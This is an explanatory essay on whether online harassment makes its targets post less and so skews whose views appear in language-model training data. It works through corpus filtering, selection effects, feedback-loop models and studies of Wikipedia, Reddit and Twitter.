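# Does online harassment skew whose views appear in AI training data?

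## The claim and the steps it depends on

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write from text that people have posted in public. Online harassment, meaning abusive, threatening or degrading behaviour aimed at a person or group, can make its targets post less. If it does, the views of the people who are harassed most may be scarce in the text, and so in the models. Harassment probably does skew training data in this way to some extent, because evidence supports several of the steps. But no known study follows the effect all the way from the abuse to a model's answers, and nobody can yet quantify it.

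### From public posts to a model

A model's training starts with pretraining, in which developers run a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, through the model and adjust its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word. Most of the text comes from a crawl, in which software follows links from one web page to another and saves a copy of whatever it can open. Crawlers mostly can't reach private chats and closed groups. The best-known public crawl is Common Crawl, run by a nonprofit foundation. It supplied most of the corpus described in *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models whose developers publish their data recipe. The corpus of the previous generation, OLMo 2, also included academic papers, mathematics, computer code and Wikipedia, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026).

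Developers then discard most of the crawl. For *Olmo 3*, heuristic rules (against boilerplate, or lines with too many digits) cut 76% of the pool, while a list of banned words in web addresses cut roughly 1%. *From Data to Device* (2026), a German project, reports counts for a single snapshot of Common Crawl. Of its 2.3 billion documents, 19.2 million passed the language filter and 3.7 million of those passed the rules on document quality. A profanity filter then removed fewer than 1% of the documents that reached it, though earlier rules had presumably removed some profane pages already. Removing duplicates left 1.9 million documents, or 0.08% of the original. Some developers also use a classifier to score pages for quality. OLMo 2's developers kept only the top 10% of web pages that had already passed a first round of filtering. Filters for language and quality therefore make the largest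 cuts, and filters for offensive words can remove few pages by comparison.

In post-training, the last stage, developers use further examples, often with human or model feedback, to shape how the pretrained model answers people. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 used 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for pretraining and 45 billion for post-training, which is less than 1% as many. Post-training has a disproportionate influence for its size. According to scientists in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the international report of that name, improvements in AI capability increasingly depend on this stage. Developers also write, commission or generate much of the text for it, so it need not have the same gaps as the web.

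### The argument of 2021

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) made the best-known version of this argument in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which criticises the race towards ever larger models. In the section "Size Doesn't Guarantee Diversity", they argue that even a corpus as vast as Common Crawl doesn't represent everybody, because people drop out at each stage and those who remain are more likely to hold the dominant view, which they call hegemonic.

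The first step is access to the internet, which is uneven, so web text over-represents young people and people in rich countries. About a third of the world was still offline in 2024, according to the *Diversity report 2024* from W3C, which sets the web's technical standards. Those who do get online find platforms that are less welcoming to marginalised groups, partly because of how they are moderated. Some people in these groups set up their own places to talk, which a crawler may miss. The paper's example is older adults who blog about ageism. Crawlers follow links, and fewer links lead to these blogs than to more popular ones.

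Filtering removes more text. To build the corpus for GPT-3, its 2020 model, OpenAI trained a classifier to pick out the Common Crawl pages that most resembled pages linked from the discussion site Reddit. Another collection, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, excludes any page containing a word from a list of about 400, most of them related to sex. This rule also removes pages by and for LGBTQ people that use a word like *twink*. Bender and colleagues did not count these losses, and they wrote that what else the GPT-3 filter had removed was unknown. Auditors have since counted some of the losses.

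The last step in the argument is a feedback loop. People who can post easily keep adding text and building platforms to suit their own outlook. This makes the platforms less diverse, which reduces the weight of everyone else's contributions. In a talk later that year, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2021) put the same case as four questions: who has access, who is subject to moderation, which parts of the internet developers scrape, and whom the filters remove.

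Harassment takes up only a few sentences of this. Most of the argument would stand if nobody had ever sent an abusive message.

### What the cited evidence shows

The paper gives two sets of numbers about who takes part, and one body of case evidence about abuse.

OpenAI built the training set of GPT-2, its 2019 model, from pages that Reddit posts linked to, so Bender and colleagues asked who used the site. In a 2016 survey by Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. The Pew page they cite, *Seven-in-Ten Reddit Users Get News on the Site*, also reports that only 4% of US adults used Reddit. Reddit users chose the links but did not necessarily write the linked pages, and the survey did not cover who did. The 67% figure is also out of date. In Pew's 2026 survey, 27% of men and 23% of women used Reddit, which makes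 the user base about 54% male if the adult population is half men and half women. Neither survey covers why women used the site less than men. Abuse could be part of the reason, as could the site's topics or the habits of its first users.

The Wikipedia figure has the same weakness. Bender and colleagues cite surveys in which 8.8–15% of the encyclopedia's editors were women or girls. Later numbers are similar: Wiki Education, a nonprofit that brings students in as editors, reported in 2025 that 14% of editors worldwide identified as women in the most recent survey by the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the site. The gap is not confined to gender, for only 3% of editors in the United States were Black, against 14.2% of the population. (The gender figure does depend on who asks. The Signpost (2024), the newspaper of Wikipedia's volunteers, found somewhat more balanced ratios in the raw results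 of a different survey.)

Researchers have offered many explanations for the gender gap. Minguillón, of the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, found that time spent on unpaid care work seems to be a critical factor, but a lack of digital skills does not. Ford and Wajcman, in *‘Anyone can edit’, not everyone does*, point to Wikipedia's infrastructure. In a 2023 review, Ferran-Ferrer, Boté-Vericad and Minguillón group the contributing factors into three families, one of which they call "the systemic problem". Harassment may well be one of the causes, but the 14% share results from all of them together, so it can't be used to work out how many women would edit if the abuse stopped.

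The evidence about abuse comes from a 2020 essay by the sociologist Leslie Kay Jones. Jones used digital ethnography, the close observation of what people do and say online, to document several cases on Twitter. People received death threats and then lost their own accounts, while the accounts that had sent the threats stayed up. Jones reported that harassment on Twitter affected a wide range of groups, including trans people, sex workers, immigrants, disabled people and victims of domestic abuse.

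Jones's cases show that this happens, but not how often, because measuring that would also require counting the targets who kept their accounts and the abusers who lost theirs. On a slide in the September talk, Bender made the stronger claim that accounts that receive death threats are "more likely to be suspended" than those that send them. This is a claim about rates, which Jones's cases alone cannot support. Rates are hard to measure because platforms make these decisions largely out of public view. That difficulty led Thach, Mayworm and colleagues (2022) to also use ethnography in *(In)visible moderation*, a study of Twitch and Reddit.

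Other sources support the general pattern. Amnesty International UK's *Why is Twitter still not acting when it receives reports* describes how Rochelle Ritchie, a US political analyst, reported death threats to Twitter, which replied that they broke none of its rules on hateful conduct. *Building Solidarity Amid Hostility* (2024), a study of fat people's online communities, cites earlier research finding that platforms often fail to remove hate speech and harassment aimed at marginalised groups, and that they remove a disproportionate amount of what members of those groups post. It also cites work in which harassment kept people out of gaming and virtual-reality communities.

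That last finding is closer to the claim than Jones's cases are. A suspended Twitter user stopped posting because the company removed the account, not because of the threats. Withdrawal means that people post less in public, by leaving, avoiding topics, or moving to private or smaller spaces. Suspension and withdrawal both leave fewer posts for a crawler to find, but they have different causes, would need different remedies, and require different evidence.

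Bender and colleagues also don't have both percentages and harassment cases for any one group on the same site. They have percentages for men and women on Reddit and Wikipedia, and harassment cases for a much more varied set of people on Twitter.

### Four meanings of "representation"

"Whose views appear" can refer to at least four properties of a text, and people tend to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

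One is **who wrote the text**. The surveys of Reddit and Wikipedia come closest to measuring this, but they count users or editors, not words.

Another is **whom it mentions**. Women are about 14% of Wikipedia's editors, but 20% of the biographies on the English edition are about women, up from less than 16% ten years earlier, according to Wiki Education. A campaign to write more biographies of women can raise the second figure without changing the first. The distinction between who writes and who is mentioned also matters in research on moderation. Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues (2022), in *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups*, audited the model Twitter used to decide which mildly abusive posts to stop amplifying. They found that it over-penalised identity terms, slurs that groups had reclaimed, and counterspeech, meaning replies that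 push back against abuse. A strength of their method is that it needed no labels for users' demographics, but this also means the results concern words, and a post containing "gay" may come from anybody. A mention can also be friendly or vicious. *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models* (2023) addresses this by defining representational bias as an imbalance in how a model's output portrays different groups.

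Text also differs in **the language variety it uses**. The usual example is African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English. Many Black Americans use it, but not all do, and those who do may write quite differently in a job application. A filter that misclassifies it as hostile will therefore remove only some of what Black authors write. Measuring how much of a corpus is in this variety is also not the same as measuring how much of it Black people wrote.

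The last is **which opinion it expresses**, which is what "views" refers to, and it does not follow from the other three. Pew Research Center's *Demographic profiles of regular social media news consumers in the United States* (2025) reports that in August 2025, 67% of regular news users on both Reddit and X (formerly Twitter) were men. But 63% of those on Reddit were Democrats or leaned that way, while 56% of those on X were Republicans or leaned that way. In 2016, 47% of Reddit's news users already called themselves liberal, compared with about 24% of all adults. Party is a crude measure of opinion, and a site that leans Democratic can still be full of contempt for women. Still, knowing that a site's users are mostly young men is not enough to establish which opinions they hold.

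In places, Bender and colleagues go straight from who takes part to the statement that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in the training data than in the general population. They may be right, but the evidence in that part of the paper is about users, moderation and word lists, and doesn't include a measurement of how often any opinion appears in a corpus.

### The links in the chain

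The claim about harassment is also a claim about a comparison that nobody can observe directly. It sets the existing corpus against the one that people would have written if nobody had harassed them. A comparison with each group's share of the population is a different exercise, and it picks up every other reason for which people stay offline or keep quiet. For harassment to skew the views in a model, all of the following must hold:

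1. Harassment makes some of its targets withdraw, and they would have gone on posting without it.
2. The loss is uneven. Either some groups meet more harassment or they react to it more strongly, so that their output falls by a larger fraction than everyone else's.
3. Crawlers would have collected the missing posts, and they do not collect a replacement from wherever the authors went instead.
4. The difference survives filtering. If a filter would have deleted the missing posts anyway, their absence changes nothing.
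5. The missing text would have changed the mix of opinions. This can happen because the group as a whole thinks differently from other people, or because the members who stop posting think differently from the members who carry on.
6. The mix of opinions in the pretraining corpus affects what the model writes, and post-training does not wash the effect out.

The effect disappears if any step in the list fails completely, and shrinks if a step holds only weakly. The fifth step is easy to overlook. Harassment could silence half of a group without changing the balance of opinion, if that half agreed with everyone else. It could also remove nearly all the text on a subject by silencing the few people who wrote about it.

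The feedback loop is not on the list because the claim does not depend on it. A single round of withdrawal would be enough to skew a corpus. The loop adds the prediction that the skew will grow over time, as each group that leaves makes the community less welcoming for those who remain. Testing that would take measurements of the same community over several years.

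## How much a group's silence can change a corpus

When people stop posting, the change in a corpus depends on how much their group's output falls relative to everyone else's, and on which members stop. Both effects are easy to calculate with the right inputs, but researchers lack most of these for harassment, so the calculations have to use invented round numbers in place of the missing ones.

### The group's share of the text

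Suppose that without harassment a group would write a share p of the text. Harassment cuts the group's output to some fraction of what it would have been, and it may cut everyone else's output as well. The group's fraction divided by everyone else's is the participation ratio, r. If the group writes 72% of what it would have written and everyone else writes 90%, r is 0.8. The group's new share of the text is

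pr / (pr + 1 − p)

The numerator is the text the group still writes, and the denominator adds everyone else's text. If abuse made all users write half as much, r would be 1 and no group's share would change, though the corpus would be half the size.

| Share without harassment | r = 0.99 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% | 0.80% | 0.50% |
| 20% | 19.8% | 16.7% | 11.1% |
| 50% | 49.7% | 44.4% | 33.3% |

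A 1% drop in a group's output barely changes its share of the corpus. If a group that wrote 20% of the text writes half as much, it keeps more than half of its share, because the total shrinks too. This effect is tiny for small groups, so a group that wrote 1% of the text loses almost half its share when it writes half as much. The formula also means that harassment multiplies the ratio of the group's text to everyone else's by r. At r = 0.5, a ratio of 1 to 4 becomes 1 to 8.

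The formula depends on how much text a group loses. The number of people who quit is a poor guide to this, because a few people write a great deal of what appears online. *Disproportionate Voices* (2025), a study of news comments, scores users on how far they exceed an equal share of the comments, where 0 means an equal share. The most active 1% scored between 23 and 30, while other active groups averaged about 3. Suppose one member in every hundred writes a quarter of a group's text. If that member stops, r falls to 0.75 and a group with 20% of the corpus shrinks to 15.8%. If one of the other 99 stops instead, the group keeps 19.9%.

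Shares of posts can also move much further than shares of users. Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, weighted respondents to a national election survey by how often they said they posted about politics. On Twitter in 2020, Democratic voters led by about 45 percentage points in posts. By 2024 the site's users still leaned slightly Democratic, but Republicans had a modest lead in posts, a swing of roughly 50 points. If only the two parties posted, the split went from about 72.5–27.5 to 47.5–52.5, so Democrats' output relative to Republicans' fell to around a third of its earlier level. The study compares two dates and does not isolate the effect of harassment, and Twitter changed its owner and name in between. Törnberg does not attribute the swing to abuse, but it shows that a large group's relative output can fall by about two thirds in four years.

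### Which members stop

The formula treats the members of a group as interchangeable. To see what this leaves out, suppose a corpus would have held 100 posts of equal length, 20 of them by the group. Suppose also that 60% of the group holds some opinion V, so 12 of its posts express V and 8 do not. If half of the members who hold V stop posting and everyone else continues, the group has 14 posts left, 6 of them expressing V, in a corpus of 94.

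| | Without harassment | Half of V's holders stop | Same loss, spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's share of all text | 20% | 14.9% | 14.9% |
| V's share of the group's text | 60% | 43% | 60% |
| Group's statements of V, as a share of all text | 12% | 6.4% | 8.9% |

In the last column, the six lost posts come from both camps in proportion. The participation ratio is 0.7 in both cases and the group's new share of the corpus is the same, but the group's statements of V fall much further when only V's holders leave. The share formula also gives V's new share of the group's text if we treat that text as the corpus and V's holders as the group. With p at 60% and r at 0.5, the result is 43%.

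This second loss can matter more than the first. If a group only shrinks, its remaining posts still accurately represent what its members think. Here, V has gone from the majority view in the group's text to a minority view, so anyone who read all 14 posts would wrongly conclude that most members reject it. The loss is also hard to detect, because an auditor who counts authors by group measures only the first row of the table. For example, if 5% of the group's posts express some view and everyone who writes them leaves, the group's share falls only from 20% to 19.2%, but the view disappears from its text. Weighting the group's posts to restore its share doesn't help, because V would still make up 43% of the group's text.

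The effect on the corpus as a whole may be smaller. If 30% of everyone else's posts also express V, V falls from 36% of all text to 31.9%. The group's silence distorts the record of its own opinions more than it changes how often V appears in the corpus.

Selection can instead make a group's remaining text look more distinctive than the group is, if the members who leave are the ones who agree with outsiders. Something similar seems to happen with political parties. Törnberg found that people who feel warmly towards their own party and coldly towards the other one post the most about politics. Between 2020 and 2024, posting declined across the board, but its link with hostility grew stronger, particularly on Twitter, so the remaining text comes increasingly from each party's most hostile members.

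Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, studied r/politics, a large Reddit community where every submission must link to a news article. They found that 74.4% of the links went to liberal-leaning sources, while 58.6% of active members called themselves liberal. If each link reflected its poster's politics, liberals would be posting at about twice the rate of other members. That assumption is doubtful, since a conservative can link to a liberal newspaper. Zhao and colleagues also note that some people may simply like posting less. Neither they nor Törnberg measured harassment here, but their figures still make it hard to assume that the people who post are a random sample of their group.

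### Why a larger corpus keeps the error

One might hope that trillions of words are enough to average out such gaps. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an identity that explains why they are not. It applies to any average calculated from incomplete records, such as the proportion of people who hold an opinion:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The error is the average in the records minus the true average for the whole population. The fraction of the population in the records is f, so the middle term is zero when nobody is missing and grows as f shrinks. The standard deviation, σ, measures the spread of opinion. It is zero if everybody agrees and, on a yes-or-no question, largest when the population splits evenly. The correlation between appearing in the records and holding the opinion is ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. If people with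 the opinion are less likely to appear, ρ is negative and the average in the records is too low.

The identity follows from algebra. The error equals the covariance between appearing in the records and holding the opinion, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a variable that is 1 for people in the records and 0 for everyone else is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f gives the middle term. Meng has to assume that the recorded answers are true, but nothing about why people are missing.

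In the example with V, the population is the 100 posts that people would have written, and 94 of them exist, so f is 0.94 and the middle term is 0.253. For the group's statements of V, σ is 0.325 and ρ is −0.684. This correlation is unusually strong because all six missing posts expressed V. The product of the three terms is −0.056, which is the fall from 12% to 6.4%.

If the site runs ten times as long, people write 940 posts instead of the 1,000 they would have written. None of the three terms changes, so the error stays the same. A larger corpus reduces random noise, but it doesn't reduce this error because the same people are still missing. Raising f would help, but a more thorough crawl can only add posts that exist somewhere, so it can't recover posts that people decided not to write.

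Meng converts the error into an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen answers that would be about as accurate. It is roughly f/(1 − f) divided by ρ². For a huge corpus with the proportions above, it is about 33 posts. Much weaker correlations also greatly reduce it. With ρ at 0.05 and half the population on record, the effective sample size is at most 400, even if that half is 115 million American voters. Meng estimated ρ at about −0.005 for people who said they would vote for Donald Trump in 2016. At that level, answers from 2.3 million people are worth about 400 random ones. Meng warns that more data of this kind makes us more confident in a wrong answer.

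Later surveys support this, including two in which the pollsters had already balanced the sample by demographic group. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, examined a survey of 60,000 Americans before the 2024 election. The pollsters had matched respondents to the adult population on traits such as gender and race. Trump voters were still underrepresented, with a correlation of −0.0030 among verified voters. With all respondents included, California's 4,035 answers gave an estimate about as accurate as 13 randomly sampled answers would.

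Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared surveys with official vaccination counts in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*. By May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points, while a well-designed panel of about 1,000 people was off by 4.2 points. Part of the Facebook survey's error came from not weighting for race and education. But the US Census Bureau's own survey weighted for both and still overestimated uptake by more than ten points. So among people of the same race and education, those who answered were probably more likely to be vaccinated than those who did not. As with V, a sample can include the right number of people from a group and still have the wrong mix of their views.

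Nobody can estimate ρ from the records alone, because they include only people who appeared. Chooi could compare survey data with the election result, and Bradley and colleagues had the official count, but a corpus has no equivalent. Chooi also used the correlation from 2016 to correct the raw 2024 figures, which cut the typical error in Trump's state vote shares from 13 points to 5. To do the same for a corpus, somebody would need at least one case in which they knew what the silent people would have written. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), a review of methods for such data, describes data quality, meaning ρ, as the only one of the three terms that an analyst can control. Survey designers control it by drawing people at random, which a developer who collects text after the fact can't do.

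The identity is also harder to interpret when the records contain mistakes. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, points out that ρ then reflects every kind of error, so a large value need not mean that the sample was unrepresentative, and a small one can result from errors that cancel out. In text, a classifier that sorts posts by opinion may misread sarcasm, and people who fear abuse may stay and write something milder than they believe. Such self-censorship changes what posts contain, whereas Meng's ρ was designed for the problem of missing posts.

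### When some leave, do others follow?

In all these calculations the loss happens once, but Bender and colleagues predicted that it would compound. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) mathematically models a similar process among people who use a machine-learning system, such as a speech recogniser.

Time in their model runs in rounds. The developer trains the system on data from its current users and picks the version with the lowest average error. Large groups count for more in that average, so the system tends to suit them better. Each user then decides whether to stay, and the worse the system works for a group, the more of its members quit. A fixed number of newcomers joins each group, and the developer trains the system again. For each group,

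users next round = users now × ν(error) + b

where ν is the fraction who stay and b is the number of newcomers. Suppose that the fraction who quit equals the error rate and that 1,000 people join each round. A group that meets errors 10% of the time settles at 10,000 users, the point at which 1,000 leave and 1,000 arrive. At an error rate of 50% it settles at 2,000.

Even groups that start out equal can become unequal. In one simulation, two groups of the same size began with similar, high accuracy. Chance then made one slightly smaller, the retrained system shifted towards the other, and on most runs accuracy for the shrinking group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. This happens when improving the system for one group makes it sufficiently worse for the other and users react strongly enough to errors. Hashimoto and colleagues illustrate it with a system that has to output a single number,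 when one group wants −1 and the other wants +1. Zero is a fair compromise, but for a plausible choice of the user retention function ν, the slightest imbalance moves the system towards one group until it outputs exactly what that group wants. This instability would not arise if the system could serve both groups well at once.

The researchers also tried the model on an autocomplete tool. They paid online workers to retype tweets, some of them in African American Language, using versions of the tool trained on different mixtures of text, and asked whether they would keep using it. The researchers took the retention rates from the workers' answers but simulated the decline over time, because a live experiment would have cost too much.

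In this model a group can shrink but never vanish, since newcomers keep arriving. *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) models a recommender system with mainstream and niche users but no fixed inflow of newcomers. If the mainstream share is above a certain threshold, the niche users eventually all leave. The threshold depends on how easily the system can tell the two kinds of user apart. The paper also analyzes about 410 million interactions on a commercial music service. Close to half of the listeners who mostly chose niche items went 30 days without using the service, compared with a quarter of those who mostly chose popular ones. Poor recommendations are a likely reason, though people with niche tastes may also be quicker to switch services.

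Most of the assumptions in Hashimoto's model fit badly for people who post text:

- **Why people leave.** In the model they leave because the system works badly for them. Someone who gives up a forum after threats leaves because of other people, and how well a future chatbot handles their writing has nothing to do with it.
- **What the developer trains on.** The model uses data from current users only. A crawl also collects posts that people wrote years before they left, so departures thin out a corpus slowly.
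- **Who arrives.** The number of newcomers is constant. A site with a reputation for abuse may put them off, which would make the decline worse than the model predicts.
- **Who stays.** Each group's data keeps the same distribution however many members leave. That rules out selection within a group, so V could never fall from 60% to 43%.

Abuse could replace error in the equation, but the decline would then reinforce itself only if each remaining member received more abuse as the group shrank. This would happen if abusers kept sending the group the same total number of messages, because halving the group would double what each member receives. But abusers might instead lose interest when there are fewer people to attack, and then the decline would stop by itself. The equation doesn't show which would happen.

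The spiral of silence, the theory that Zhao and colleagues set out to measure, is a better fit for people who post. People who think that they are in the minority keep quiet for fear of isolation, so their opinion looks rarer than it is, and more of those who share it keep quiet. This loop depends on what people see on the site, not on a machine-learning system. The theory also predicts that people's opinions affect whether they stay silent, which Hashimoto's model leaves out. In 439 survey responses from members of twelve political communities on Reddit, people who believed that their opinion was in the minority stayed silent 72.1% of the time, and they were half as likely to post as people who believed that they were in the majority. The survey covers a single period, so it supports the claim that people who feel outnumbered keep quiet, but it doesn't show that their silence leads others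 to do the same. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research in which fear of personal attack is one reason for silence, but disagreement alone may be enough.

Hashimoto's loop is more realistic in post-training, where users' reactions can change the system they use. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of identical language models on simulated feedback, one from a 90% Democratic audience and the other from a 90% Republican one. The two models in a pair then chose different answers to 12–41% of new survey questions on which the parties are far apart. In a smaller test, pooling both audiences' feedback cut the disagreement from 31.9% to 3.8%. If one group stopped using a model for any reason, the developer would lose that group's feedback. Real audiences are probably much less lopsided, and the full cycle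 of choosing a model, rating its answers and retraining it has only been simulated.

A feedback loop in pretraining text can make a view rarer without anyone leaving. Models write text, people post it, and crawlers collect it for the next model. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, found that whether a bias grows over such cycles depends largely on whether the model's output resembles a random sample of its training data. A model that expressed the group's version of V in 6.4% of its text, the same share as in its training data, would roughly preserve the loss. A model that overproduced the most common opinions would make V rarer in each new corpus, even if the harassment had stopped.

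## Whether harassment makes its targets post less

The argument starts from the claim that abuse makes its targets post less than they otherwise would. Researchers can't ethically test this by abusing people at random, so they have followed people who had already been attacked, or run experiments on what happens after an attack, such as when somebody reports it to the platform. Their results suggest that targets do post less, mostly by small amounts, though the drop may be much larger among newcomers. People who only read the abuse seem to post more.

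### Before and after an attack

The largest study concerns Wikipedia, where every registered editor has a "talk page" on which others can leave comments. *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia* (Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier, 2023) covers 57 million of these comments, left for 8.5 million editors over 20 years on the six most active language editions. The study scored each comment with Perspective, Google's classifier for toxic text. It counted a comment as toxic if it scored at least 0.8 on any of six scales, such as insult or threat. A score of 0.8 means that about eight in ten people would be expected to describe the comment that way. Comments on an editor's talk page are usually aimed at that editor, so the toxic ones are closer to harassment than toxic text in general is.

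The researchers then counted active days, meaning days with at least one edit, in the 100 days before and the 100 days after a toxic comment. A plain before-and-after comparison would mislead, because activity may fall over time anyway. They therefore made the same comparison for editors of similar activity who had received only nontoxic comments, and subtracted one change from the other:

loss = (before − after, toxic comment) − (before − after, nontoxic comment)

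The loss ranged from 0.3 active days on the Italian edition to 1.9 on the French one. On the English edition, by far the largest, it was 1.2 days. The ranking of languages means little, since the classifier may be stricter in one than in another. Higher toxicity scores were associated with larger losses. The researchers also found that classifier errors would generally make the estimated loss too small.

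These averages combine editors who carried on as before, editors who took a break and editors who never came back. Newcomers often leave anyway. On English Wikipedia, 47% of editors stop after their first edit, while only 0.7% of those who reach their hundredth stop there. But in all six editions, editors were more likely to leave when a toxic comment followed an edit. People who received one after their first or second edit were 1.8 times less likely to continue than those who did not.

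That last figure may be too high because Smirnov and colleagues linked each toxic comment to the editor's most recent edit before it. If an editor loses interest and quits, then receives an insult a month later, the calculation counts this as a departure after a toxic comment. Most insults probably arrive soon after the edit that provoked them, which limits the problem. The estimate of lost days is less vulnerable because nontoxic comments can also arrive after an editor has left, so the subtraction should cancel much of the error.

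A harder problem is that insults usually follow a dispute. Two editors fight over an article, one deletes the other's work, and an angry message follows. The loser might well have given up without the message. Smirnov and colleagues acknowledge this and seem to have become more cautious about it. Their 2023 preprint was titled *Toxic comments reduce the activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*. The journal version replaces "reduce" with "are associated with", though the estimated losses are identical.

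Reddit users show larger drops in activity, but the evidence is weaker. *Personal attacks decrease user activity in social networking platforms* (Urbaniak, Ptaszyński and colleagues, 2021) used posts and comments by 148,317 users, drawn from two days in the summer of 2020, to find people who had and had not received personal attacks. The analysis covers 3,673 users, about half of them from the attacked group, over roughly two weeks, and compares how much each person posted in the second week with the first.

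| Direct attacks received in the first week | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in weekly posts and comments, all users | −2.1 | −8.3 | −12.6 | −25.6 | −59.4 |
| Average proportional change, users with at most 44 in the first week | +5% | +11% | −9% | −35% | −70% |

The drop in the top row grows with every attack, but regression to the mean could explain part of it. Somebody who writes 300 comments in an unusually busy week will attract more attacks than usual, and will probably write fewer comments the next week even if nobody attacks them. The bottom row reduces this problem by leaving out the heaviest users, and there a single attack has no visible effect. The large drops after three and four attacks come from 13 and 7 people, respectively.

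Urbaniak and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that accounts for earlier activity. It predicts 24 posts and comments in the second week for an otherwise average user who received no attacks on their posts, 22 after one attack and 15 after four. The main coefficient behind this decline has a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, and the model is only slightly better than one based on earlier activity alone. The decline could also occur because people who join a heated argument attract abuse while it lasts and go quiet when it ends.

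Five of the six authors were founders or employees of Samurai Labs, the company whose proprietary software identified the attacks. The company also prepared the data and contributed 3,000 Polish złoty (less than $1,000) to the research. The paper recommends detection technology to platforms, so the company had an interest in the result. Urbaniak, who had no such ties, designed the study and did the statistics. The code and anonymised data are public. In one test, over 93% of the direct attacks the software flagged were genuine, but in another it missed about a quarter of all attacks. So some people in the unattacked group had probably received abuse too, which would make the difference between the groups look smaller than it was.

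### A simulated project that dies out

Smirnov and colleagues also simulated much worse toxicity on Wikipedia. In the extreme case, almost all of the simulated editors disappeared, though it is clear from the model's rules that this is not a forecast.

Simulated editors join over 2,000 days, in the same daily numbers as real newcomers did during a fairly stable period of English Wikipedia. Each makes edits at random intervals, and after the Nth edit leaves with probability

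T × P(leave after edit N, toxic) + (1 − T) × P(leave after edit N, nontoxic)

The researchers took both probabilities from the real data. T is the level of toxicity, from 0 to 1. At T = 1, every editor leaves at the rate observed after toxic comments, as if every edit had drawn one. In reality, according to the preprint, about 80,000 editors of the English edition had received a toxic comment, or 1.3% of those who had received any comment.

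The model also adds no newcomers in the last 2,000 of its 4,000 days, so the group can only shrink during that time, even if everyone is polite. The effect of toxicity therefore shows in the gap between the polite and toxic versions, which is large. In the preprint's simpler simulation, 1,000 editors joined on the first day and nobody joined later. About 200 stayed for the long term in the nontoxic environment, and almost none in the toxic one. But when one new editor arrived every day, the project survived even in the toxic environment, and grew in the nontoxic one. So whether the project dies out depends on the supply of newcomers as well as on abuse.

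The model also assumes that the comments cause the whole difference between the two leaving rates. If article disputes explain part of it, or if some editors had already left before they were insulted, the simulation exaggerates the damage. The model also assumes that people never get used to abuse, beyond the general tendency of experienced editors to stay.

In a milder scenario, each newcomer receives a toxic comment after their first edit and another after their second, and nobody singles them out after that. This alone considerably reduces the number of active editors. A small, determined group could attempt something like this against newcomers who write about a particular subject, whereas insulting every edit on Wikipedia would take a great deal of work.

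### When somebody intervenes

A dispute can cause both the abuse and the target's silence. Researchers can avoid this problem with an experiment that randomly varies what happens after the abuse, since they can't assign the abuse itself. For *The Economics of Content Moderation*, Jiménez-Durán (2021) collected about 6,000 tweets containing hateful slurs, each from a different user, and reported a random half of them to Twitter for breaking its rules on hateful conduct. Most of the tweets were replies, so Jiménez-Durán could also follow the people they were sent to.

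Twitter removed 3.5% of the reported tweets within three weeks and 2.1% of the unreported ones. The reports had no significant effect on how active the tweets' authors were or how much hate they posted. But the people they had replied to became 10% more active, or 13.4% if human raters had judged the reply to be an attack. Jiménez-Durán estimated that these increases amount to 10 and 13 more minutes a week, based on the numbers of tweets and likes and typical typing and reading speeds. The number of tweets alone also increased, so targets did write more.

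The effect is oddly large for so few removals. If the extra removals explained all of it, 1.4% of the targets would account for a 10% rise in the average, and each of them would have had to become about eight times as active. Jiménez-Durán rejects this explanation because reporting did not significantly increase removals among tweets that attacked someone. A change in the attackers' behaviour doesn't seem to explain the rise either, as they were about as likely as before to mention the same person again.

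The remaining suggestion is that Twitter imposed penalties that outsiders can't see, such as locking an account for a few days. Twitter did notify Jiménez-Durán of violations in about 6% of cases where no penalty was visible. Targets who had also reported the tweet might have received the same kind of notice and felt safer or vindicated. Hidden penalties make the result easier to explain, but they aren't enough. If visible and hidden penalties together reached 8% of the attackers, the targets of those attackers would still have had to more than double their activity. Also, only targets who had reported the tweet would get a notice, and in a survey for the same paper, 32% of Twitter users had ever reported anything. If a third of the targets reported the tweet, each of them would have had to become about five times as active.

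The simplest way out is that the true effect is smaller than 10%. The p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 1% to 19%. Near the bottom of that range, notices to a few targets could plausibly explain the result, while at 10% they probably could not. (For attacks alone, the interval is about 3% to 23%.)

Later accounts repeat the finding but don't resolve the puzzle. ProMarket's *The economics of content moderation on social media* (2022), a summary by Jiménez-Durán, gives the same 13 minutes and 13% for attacked users, and again reports no effect on the people who posted the tweets. A working paper version, *The economics of content moderation*, describes the experiments as pre-registered. The registration, *Content Moderation and Online Behavior* (2021), lists effects on other users among the main outcomes, so the result is unlikely to be a chance finding among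 dozens of comparisons, though it still needs replication.

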